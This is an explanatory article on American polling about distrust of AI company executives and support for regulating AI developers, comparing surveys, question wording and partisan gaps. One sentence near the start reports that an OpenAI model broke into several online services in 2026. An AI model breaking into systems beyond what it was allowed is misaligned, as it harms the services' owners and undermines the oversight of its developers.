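# Public distrust of AI company leaders and support for regulating AI developers on the left and right

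## What do "distrust of AI leaders" and "support for regulation" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of everyday politics after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and its competitors soon released their own. Polls soon found that most people wanted governments to regulate AI and that few trusted the companies developing it. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 71% of people in a February 2023 KPMG study of 17 countries considered regulation necessary. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) found that only 15% of Americans trusted the companies, with Republicans and Democrats about equally doubtful.

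It is harder to say whether distrust of AI leaders explains support for regulation, partly because each phrase covers several different opinions. A voter can loathe a chief executive but want no new laws, or admire the executive and still want the company inspected.

### Who the AI leaders are and what they decide

The term AI leaders covers the chief executives, founders and best-known investors of companies that build or supply advanced AI. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the pollster Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine of them. The list in Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs overwhelmingly distrusted by young* is a fair guide to whom the term covers. It includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (maker of the chatbot Claude), Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, who founded the AI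 company xAI. The other three are Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, and Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, who lead Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses.

AI company leaders decide what their companies train models to do, how long to test a model, when to release it and whom to tell when something goes wrong. TechSpot reported, for instance, that an OpenAI model broke into several online services in 2026 and that the company then said it was slowing a release. Much of this depends on promises. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) lists the voluntary pledges AI companies had just made at the White House, including testing security before release, letting outsiders look for flaws and building systems that tell users when a machine made something.

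### Four opinions that polls mix

Favorability is the simplest thing to measure. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports answers to the question "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion" of a list of technology executives. This question measures whether people like an executive, which they may do or not do for many reasons, including party politics in Musk's case. People can also like a company without trusting its leader. In a December 2025 survey published by Climate Power (2026), 78% of respondents had a favorable opinion of Google, but at least 65% of the young adults in the CNBC poll said they did not trust Pichai to act responsibly on AI. The comparison is loose because the two polls covered different age groups, but the gap is very wide.

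Institutional trust is the expectation that a company or government will act competently and in the public interest. Some people distrust a company because they suspect it will put profit or power ahead of everyone else, while others doubt its competence. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 Americans talking about AI in spring 2026, and a few remarked that even AI's builders do not seem to feel in control (*Focus Poll*, 2026).

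Pollsters often ask about companies' competence and motives in a single question. In April 2023 Ipsos asked how much people trusted companies to develop AI "carefully and with the public's well-being in mind"; 39% answered "not at all" and 36% "a little", according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running collection of such polls. Someone who thought the companies were well-meaning but careless would have given the same answer as someone who thought they were skilled but greedy. The difference matters for policy because fines and lawsuits can discipline a greedy company but are much less effective against one that does not understand its own product.

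The last of the four opinions is that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves, meaning to write and enforce their own rules. People can hold this opinion without any ill will toward the companies. The standard wording comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution on AI. It asks whether people agree that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry".

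All four concern people and companies. Trust in the technology is separate, though headlines often treat them as the same. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of Americans did not trust AI at all, but that figure measures their view of the technology, not of its owners. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and criticized researchers for using perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

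### Three kinds of demand

"Regulation" is at least as broad a term. Rules for AI products govern what reaches the public, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated images. Rules for developers bind the companies that train the models, often before any product exists. They can require safety tests or incident reports (notice to the authorities when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm), or make companies liable, meaning they must pay for damage. The most drastic demand is to slow or stop development, for example through a moratorium (a temporary legal ban).

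AIPI's first poll, which the firm YouGov carried out among 1,001 American voters in July 2023, happened to include all three:

| Demand | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for products | Proof in every AI-generated image that a computer made it | 76% | 9% |
| Rules for developers | Licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models | 64% | 13% |
| Slowing or stopping | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

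Support drops as the proposed measures get stricter. The questions aren't strictly comparable, because respondents read brief arguments before the ones about products and developers, and AI Impacts doesn't mention any before the one about a pause. But other polls from that year suggest the same pattern. In a March 2023 poll by the research firm Public First, 24% of Americans called banning new AI research a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. A single percentage for "support for regulation" can therefore include both people who want labels on AI-generated pictures and people who want to halt AI development.

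### Populism

Critics of AI leaders often sound populist, and commentators use that word loosely. Most political scientists now start from the definition in Mudde's *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), in which populism divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. According to the University of Oslo's glossary, populists base this division on which side they think is virtuous, whereas socialists divide society by economic position.

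Populism alone says little about what society should look like. Mudde, in *Populism in Europe*, a lecture from 2019, therefore calls it a "thin-centred" ideology, one that needs a fuller ideology to attach itself to. Either side can supply it. Two invented sentences show how:

- From the left: "The billionaires behind AI are robbing honest working people, and the politicians they bought are holding the door."
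- From the right: "Silicon Valley's elites despise ordinary families, and they are building machines to tell our children what to think."

Real speeches show the same pattern. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which trained readers grade whole speeches from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). Among the example speeches used to train those readers, one by Evo Morales, the socialist former president of Bolivia, scores 2.0, one by Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for US vice president in 2008, scores 1.5, and one by Tony Blair scores 0.

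By this standard, plenty of hostility to AI companies is not populist. For example, someone can want independent safety tests because engineers make mistakes, without making any claim about a corrupt elite.

### How to read the evidence

For a probability panel, the pollster chooses whom to invite. Ipsos draws home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's files, invites those households to join, and gives a tablet and an internet connection to people who lack them. Anyone online can volunteer for an opt-in sample, according to SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, and that openness also lets in bots that take hundreds of surveys a day. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education and other characteristics.

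Weighting corrects only part of the error in opt-in samples. In 2021 the Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in and three probability-based samples, 29,937 adults in all, and published the result as *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. The errors are concentrated among young and Hispanic respondents. Pew found that in one opt-in poll, 24% of the people who said they were Hispanic also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In another, 48% of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion, compared with 26% in Pew's own probability survey. Opt-in figures on young adults' views of AI therefore deserve extra caution.

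The margin of error measures the luck of the draw. For a result near 50% it is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25 × *d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of respondents and *d* is the design effect, a penalty for weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which gives about 3.5 percentage points either way. A simple random sample of some 790 people would have done as well. Subgroups are shakier. Ipsos's 15% came from 1,023 adults with a margin of 3.4 points, but for the 256 Republicans among them the margin was 6.5. Republicans distrusted the companies slightly more than Democrats did, by 86% to 81%, and chance alone could produce that gap.

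None of this accounts for bad questions or bogus respondents. Ipsos also says that statistical margins of error do not apply to opt-in polls, although many pollsters report them anyway.

Results also depend on which answers a survey offers. In a later AIPI survey, respondents had to choose whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. Only 50% of the same people agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" when they could also answer "not sure". The second statement is stronger, so the missing option explains only some of the difference. Questions about executives are just as sensitive to the answers offered. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC survey that offered young adults "trust" and "don't trust", and a large majority chose "don't trust" for Amodei. When Verasight let American adults say that they did not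 know Amodei, half said so, and another 24% were neutral. Many of the young adults who chose "don't trust" may have been reacting to an unfamiliar name, or to AI bosses in general.

Question wording also affects poll results. According to AI Impacts' tally, 69% of Americans in April 2023 supported a six-month pause on some AI development after reading a message in favor of one. Support was 58% in a YouGov poll that worded the question differently. When the research group Rethink Priorities presented arguments on both sides, 51% supported a pause on AI research. Wording is the most likely reason for the differences, but these were separate polls, so there could be other reasons.

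A survey experiment would settle this. Researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups within one sample and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

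An ordinary survey yields only correlations. If people who distrust AI companies also want more rules, the distrust may be why they want them, or a general dislike of big business or one alarming news story may have caused both. Interviewing the same people twice, as Annenberg did with 1,241 of its respondents, shows that they changed their minds but not why. Experiments are scarce in this field. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the studies they counted relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

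Researchers usually report experimental effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread around their average, which lets readers compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point one. If answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.2 SD would then move a person from the middle to above about 58% of the others, which is a real but small shift.

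### From Facebook to the first polls on AI executives

Distrust of AI companies began as distrust of social media companies, particularly Facebook. In a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Americans trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI more than they trusted technology companies, and they trusted Facebook especially little (GovAI 2019). A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in 2020 also found distrust of Facebook, as well as of Congress and the White House. Scientists, including those who worked in industry, were the most trusted group, so people did not yet distrust AI developers as such.

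Campaigners concluded from social media that companies' voluntary promises can't be relied on. Accountable Tech's *Broken Promises Report* cites YouTube, which pledged in 2019, after a $170 million fine, to put children's privacy first and, in the group's view, failed to protect children. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) made the same case against letting AI companies decide what comes next. Griffin was a vice president of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

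By then the companies were asking for that kind of trust. On May 4, 2023, the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI visited the White House. The same day the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, published *Nationwide Survey* (2023), a poll of 1,208 registered voters. It found that 41% wanted Congress to lead on AI rules and 20% wanted technology companies to. The other 39% were not sure, even though the option for Congress referred to the "public interest" and included a warning about companies' "profit motives". On July 21 President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. Days later some of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and Marketplace published *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023).

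YouGov finished interviewing voters for AIPI on the day of Biden's announcement. In August the institute published the result that made the issue known: 82% agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to self-regulate, and 13% disagreed. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* is openly meant to press lawmakers to act. It somewhat carelessly contrasts the 72% of voters who wanted to slow AI down with the 8% who wanted to speed it up, though according to AI Impacts' record of the answers, those numbers come from two different questions.

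The 82% figure also has weaknesses. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* notes, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Three days after YouGov finished, Ipsos showed another opt-in sample a statement worded in the opposite direction, and 48% agreed that they trusted technology companies to keep their new commitments. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 30% would have had to agree with both statements. Someone could consistently do so by expecting a company to keep a particular promise but not wanting it to write the rules. Still, the Ipsos result suggests that opinion was less firm than 82% implies. AIPI's later survey, in which 73% agreed with the sentence about self-regulation that YouGov had used, suggests the same.

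Not everyone who rejected self-regulation wanted the government to regulate instead. In the July poll, 57% preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% supported a new federal agency, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) estimated that AI was the most important political issue for fewer than 1% of Americans.

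## How far do people distrust the executives of AI companies?

The 2023 polls covered technology executives as a group. Pollsters now also ask about individual AI leaders, and their results differ widely. In April 2026, 28% of American adults had an unfavorable opinion of Sam Altman. In August, 69% of young adults said they did not trust him. Most of that difference probably comes from the answer choices respondents were given.

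### Ratings of individual leaders

The August figure comes from the CNBC and Generation Lab poll, which surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine leaders, at 35%, TechSpot reported. Altman followed with 31%, Elon Musk with 30%, Mark Zuckerberg with 29%, Sundar Pichai with 26% and Dario Amodei with 24%. Jensen Huang was somewhere between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%) of Palantir came last.

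Even a perfect random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order in the middle of the list means little. Nadella's lead over Karp is too large to be chance. Palantir's leaders may have done worst because the company helps US immigration authorities locate people to deport and supplies AI targeting systems to the Pentagon, though this is a guess.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reports an older survey with a better sample. Pew questioned 5,086 members of its randomly recruited panel between January 27 and February 2, 2025. Of these respondents, 54% viewed Musk unfavorably and 42% favorably, while 67% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably and 25% favorably. Nearly everyone had heard of both men. But AI probably had only a small effect on these ratings, because both were famous long before the AI boom, Musk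 was then leading the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending, and Zuckerberg had recently ended fact-checking on Meta's platforms.

That June, Public Policy Polling asked 541 registered voters about five technology executives in a poll sponsored by the Tech Oversight Project, the campaign group that had polled voters about AI rules in 2023. *National Survey Results* (2025) shows that 50% viewed Altman unfavorably, 14% viewed him favorably and 36% were not sure. Unfavorable ratings were higher for Zuckerberg (74%), Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos (67%) and Pichai (55%), and lower for Apple's Tim Cook (44%). The margin of error is more than four points, and the pollster introduced all five men as "executives of big tech companies", which may have biased some respondents against them before any were named.

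Fortune (2020) reported that Zuckerberg was the only chief executive of a big technology company with negative net favorability (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share). Nadella and Cook were both at +41, and Bezos was at +29. In the 2025 poll, Cook was at about −13 and Bezos at −45. Different samples and a hostile sponsor could explain some of the decline, but probably not all of Bezos's 74-point fall.

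### Why Altman gets 28% in one poll and 69% in another

*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (Verasight, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from April 21 to 23, 2026. In the survey, 28% viewed Altman unfavorably, 18% viewed him favorably, 24% said neither, and 31% said they were not familiar with him.

More than half of Verasight's respondents therefore had no opinion of Altman, an answer that CNBC's young adults could not give. Suppose Verasight had removed both of those options, and the people without an opinion had split in the same way as everyone else. The unfavorable share would have been

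27.8 / (27.8 + 17.7) ≈ 61%

without anyone changing their mind. That covers 33 of the 41 points between the two polls.

Asking about trust instead of favorability could easily account for the rest. Someone who has never heard of Altman has no reason to dislike him or to trust him with AI, so "don't trust" is the natural answer. If three quarters of the people without an opinion reasoned this way, the result would be 69%.

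Age may matter too, since Verasight interviewed adults of all ages and CNBC only those under 35. In Pew's survey, 67% of adults under 30 had an unfavorable view of Musk, 13 points more than among all adults, but for Zuckerberg the difference was only 3 points. Public Policy Polling's result is another reason not to overstate the effect of age, since half of its respondents viewed Altman unfavorably even though two thirds were over 45. Excluding those who were not sure, the unfavorable share was 78%. The questionnaire had no neutral answer, which is probably the main reason its figure is so much higher than Verasight's.

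*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found the same sensitivity in questions about AI itself. Many people choose a middle answer when surveys offer one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Still, all five surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive views. Altman's critics also outnumber his admirers in all three polls.

It isn't true of every AI leader. Verasight published the April survey's results for other executives separately, including in *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). The table shows these results beside CNBC's, with the calculation above repeated for each leader.

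| Leader | Unfavorable | Favorable | Neither | Not familiar | Unfavorable, among those with an opinion | "Don't trust" (CNBC, ages 18–34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 47% | 34% | 16% | 2% | 58% | 70% |
| Altman | 28% | 18% | 24% | 31% | 61% | 69% |
| Amodei | 13% | 12% | 24% | 50% | 52% | 75% |
| Huang | 12% | 18% | 25% | 45% | 40% | about 70% |

More Americans like Huang than dislike him, but about 70% of the young adults said they did not trust him. In Verasight's poll, the quarter of adults who had an opinion of Amodei were almost evenly divided, but he did worse in the CNBC poll than Musk, whom nearly half of adults dislike. The last two columns differ most for the two least familiar men, as one would expect if many respondents answered "don't trust" about people they didn't know.

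Musk is a useful check because almost everyone knows him. If everyone in Verasight's survey who was neutral about Musk or unfamiliar with him had chosen "don't trust", distrust of him would have reached 66%, still slightly below CNBC's 70%. The younger sample may explain the remaining gap, though sampling error could also produce a gap that small.

People readily admit that they don't know a name when a survey lets them. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) showed 2,187 registered voters a list of ten technology companies plus an invented one called Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to have heard of. At least 92% had heard of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 13 points more likely than those aged 65 or over to know OpenAI,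 so the CNBC sample probably included fewer people who had never heard of Altman.

Alex Beauchamp, an anti-data-center campaigner, told Teirstein and Yoder in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, whereas technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people". By these numbers, that fits Musk and Zuckerberg, but most Americans have no opinion of Amodei.

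### Where the 7% figure comes from

Teirstein and Yoder's June 2026 article also cites an unnamed "recent survey" in which just 7% of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. The source is almost certainly the press release for the June 2025 poll, the Tech Oversight Project's *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs’ MAGA posturing* (2025), which uses almost the same words.

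Public Policy Polling asked voters whom they trusted most to decide policy on technology issues, including AI, and gave three choices. State governments got 28%, the federal government 24% and big tech executives 7%, while 41% were not sure. The poll did not ask whether voters trusted executives with decisions affecting their lives.

The 7% are therefore the people who trusted executives more than either level of government. A voter who trusted executives a good deal, but the governor slightly more, is not counted. The figure was 5% in 2024, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *3 in 5 Americans trust federal and state government to intervene* (2024), and the difference is small enough to be chance. Both figures show how few people would put executives in charge of technology policy, but not how many trust them.

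### Republicans and Democrats

Ipsos found in 2023 that Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies about equally. The parties have since diverged on several companies. The clearest evidence is the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the most visible companies in the US. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reported that the gap had reached 12 points by May 2026. This is a difference in reputation scores, not in the percentage of each party that trusts the company. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

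Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though earlier in the year the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which might have pleased Democrats and put off Republicans. Many Republicans may not have noticed the dispute, since Alvarez and colleagues found that they were 20 points less likely than Democrats to have heard of Anthropic. The company ranked 15th of 100 and OpenAI 68th, but more of the young adults surveyed by CNBC trusted Altman than Amodei. A company's good reputation evidently does not carry over to its chief executive, at least when half the country doesn't know who he is.

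John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that AI companies other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right", after a decade when big technology companies had seemed more left-wing. Axios suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. That is plausible and fits the timing, but the rankings can't show why anyone changed their mind.

Ratings of executives show the same pattern. In the Tech Oversight Project's 2024 poll, Republicans were the group most hostile to technology executives, with 75% disapproving of Zuckerberg and 70% of Bezos. By June 2025, after several executives had courted Trump, Republican disapproval was 63% for Zuckerberg and 53% for Bezos, lower than Democratic disapproval of either man. The 2024 poll also tested critical messages about the companies, which may have raised its disapproval figures. For Altman, the 2025 press release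 gives 54% disapproval among Democrats and 34% among Republicans. Only about 18% of Republicans viewed him favorably, which leaves nearly half without an opinion.

Musk divides the parties far more than any other AI leader. Pew found that 73% of Republicans and Republican leaners viewed him favorably, compared with 12% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Republicans under 30 were more likely to view him unfavorably (47%) than those aged 50 or over (16%). Majorities in both parties disliked Zuckerberg.

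Republicans who like these executives better may still doubt their sincerity. Public Policy Polling asked voters whether technology executives believed in the steps they had taken to appeal to the administration or were "just trying to please Donald Trump". According to the press release, 70% of all voters and 54% of Trump voters chose the second answer. The question was leading because it first listed donations and other favors and mentioned critics' views of them.

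Republican trust has fallen on at least one measure. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey for Bentley University, found that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That was the highest share of any political group, but it was down from 41% a year earlier, the largest fall of any group. Gallup asked about businesses in general and Harris about individual companies, so both results can be right. Republicans are now the more trusting party, but most of them still have little or no trust.

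### AI executives in particular, or institutions in general?

Amodei attributes the bad ratings to a distrust whose causes go back decades, with AI only the latest case. Common Dreams (2026) reported that in August 2026 he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". This explanation is convenient for the head of an AI company because it puts much of the blame on others, but a fair amount of evidence supports it.

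Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, then subtracted the percentage who distrusted each group from the percentage who trusted it. AI companies scored −14. The federal government scored lower, as did large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22), social media (−23) and Hollywood (−27). Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

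Young adults seem to distrust other businesses at least as much as AI leaders. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of 18- to 29-year-olds in the Gallup survey did not trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly. Distrust of the nine leaders in the CNBC poll averaged about 73%. The age groups and answer options differ, but these figures show no sign that young adults single out AI executives. It would be surprising if they did, given how little young Americans tend to trust people in power. The Harvard Youth Poll of fall 2025, which surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29, found many of them skeptical that political leaders or systems were working for them, according to Fortune (2025).

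However, both comparisons are limited because Morning Consult and Gallup asked about each institution only in relation to its use of AI. Low scores for all of them could mean that people distrust institutions in general, or that they distrust anyone who uses AI. To distinguish between these explanations, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI companies and companies in other industries, without mentioning AI in every question.

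In January 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked 1,029 registered voters how favorably they viewed 13 industries, but not how they viewed the people who run them. Nine industries had net favorable ratings, the highest at +60. Echelon named AI, cryptocurrency and sports betting as the industries that did poorly, so voters' dislike of AI doesn't simply reflect a dislike of all industries.

The speed of recent changes is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's theory. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Distrust that built up over decades would not normally produce such a large drop in one year. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%, and was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

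Voters' suspicion of technology companies has grown relative to their suspicion of government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that in 2019, 58% of voters considered big government the greater threat to the country's future and 35% chose big technology companies. In 2026, 52% chose the technology companies and 47% the government. Morning Consult's respondents trusted the federal government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly, but someone can expect the government to handle AI badly and still worry more about how powerful the companies have become.

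Russell Brandom, the AI editor of the news site TechCrunch, argued in an essay quoted by Common Dreams that people are rejecting the industry's plans for AI because of their experience with social media. This explanation lies between general distrust and a dislike of AI executives in particular. It would fit the ratings of executives, since Facebook's founder was rated badly years before his peers were. It would also explain why people can be content with AI products and still distrust the companies. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported that in a July 2026 survey, 72% of Americans had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users described a good experience. Fewer than one in five respondents trusted the big technology companies to manage AI's development.

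## What rules do Americans want, and whom do they trust to write them?

About two thirds of Americans want the government to regulate AI more than it does now, and pollsters with different political leanings get similar figures. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Democratic-aligned polling project Navigator Research, reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September 2026 poll by Rasmussen Reports, a firm popular with conservatives, found that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI and 26% preferred to leave it to the free market.

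Support also seems to be growing. Navigator's figure rose six points in ten months, and Rasmussen's rose three points in six months. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% of adults in March 2026 thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought so in early spring 2026 and 68% in the summer. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but all four are increases.

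People agree much less about which rules they want, what they would give up for them and who should be in charge.

### Where Republicans and Democrats agree and disagree

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

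About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The parties barely differed on either goal, but according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. Hardly anyone wants humans to lose control of AI, so you can't tell much from their agreement on that goal about which laws people would accept. The disagreements are more informative because most proposed rules involve a trade-off with growth or competition.

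In May, Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters and found that 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But voters split 51% to 49% over whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

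*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of five polls about the pace of AI, including one by CBS News and YouGov. The table shows the CBS News/YouGov figures by party beside those from the other polls.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News |
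| AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Fox News |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (summer) | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% | 27 | Hendrix |

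The gap is wider on Annenberg's question than on Navigator's, though both measure support for more regulation. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a Republican administration.

Partisans agree more about AI rules than about who should make them. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) treats this as a sign of low polarization because the gap was the smallest of the eight. But it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

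The last row of the table also shows that small differences between polls can change the result. YouGov ran two of the five polls that Hendrix compared, about two weeks apart. In its poll for The Economist, 71% of registered voters, including 59% of Republicans, said AI was advancing too quickly. Its poll for CBS asked what American AI companies should do about their speed, and 55% of adults, including 41% of Republicans, wanted them to slow down or stop. The samples differ a little, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A fair number of people, especially Republicans, seem to think AI is moving too fast but don't want American companies to slow down.

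Quinnipiac got the highest figure of the five, 77%, when it asked whether companies should slow or stop "until their safety can be evaluated". With that condition, 30% wanted a complete stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. The condition gives a reason for stopping and makes the stop sound temporary.

### From general support to specific measures

Safety testing is the most popular demand. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviewers to examine those systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults backed independent safety standards for AI companies.

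Other polls show lower support for much the same thing. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters a week before Verasight. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, 13% opposed it and the rest weren't sure. Verasight's supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so its respondents had no such way out. Among AIPI's respondents who took a side, support was

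71 / (71 + 13) ≈ 85%

which is close to Verasight's 89%. Perhaps one voter in six has no view on testing, and polls that force a choice turn most of those voters into supporters.

The stated purpose of a measure affects which party supports it more. In the AIPI poll, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory testing. When the purpose was national security, support was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). Republicans were also more supportive of cybersecurity requirements and export controls, while Democrats were somewhat more supportive of government-led safety standards.

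Labels on AI-generated images were already popular in AIPI's 2023 poll. The evidence on liability is indirect. When AIPI asked voters in 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and a "no regulation" option that placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, 78% picked the standards and 8% picked no regulation. Few voters, then, want to excuse developers from every obligation. But the question combined liability with safety rules, so some people may have rejected the "no regulation" option without thinking about who should pay for damage.

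Support for slowing or stopping AI depends heavily on the alternative. When AIPI asked people to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% did. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. AIPI's results suggest that many of those people would accept mandatory standards instead.

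Public ownership is the most far-reaching of these proposals, yet it polled well. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that 69% of Verasight's respondents supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders proposes. That is 10 points more than supported national-security testing in the AIPI poll, though it seems unlikely that Americans prefer public ownership to testing. Stanciuc notes that wording affects the result and lists objections to the plan, including property rights and the risk of scaring off investors. The plan's obvious cost falls on shareholders, which makes it easy for everyone else to support.

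### What happens when a rule has a cost

Many Americans want the US to lead in AI and also want safety rules that could slow its development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported on a 2025 survey of adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. In the survey, 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. At least 59% must therefore have held both views. These people have to choose between the two goals only if a survey question states the tradeoff.

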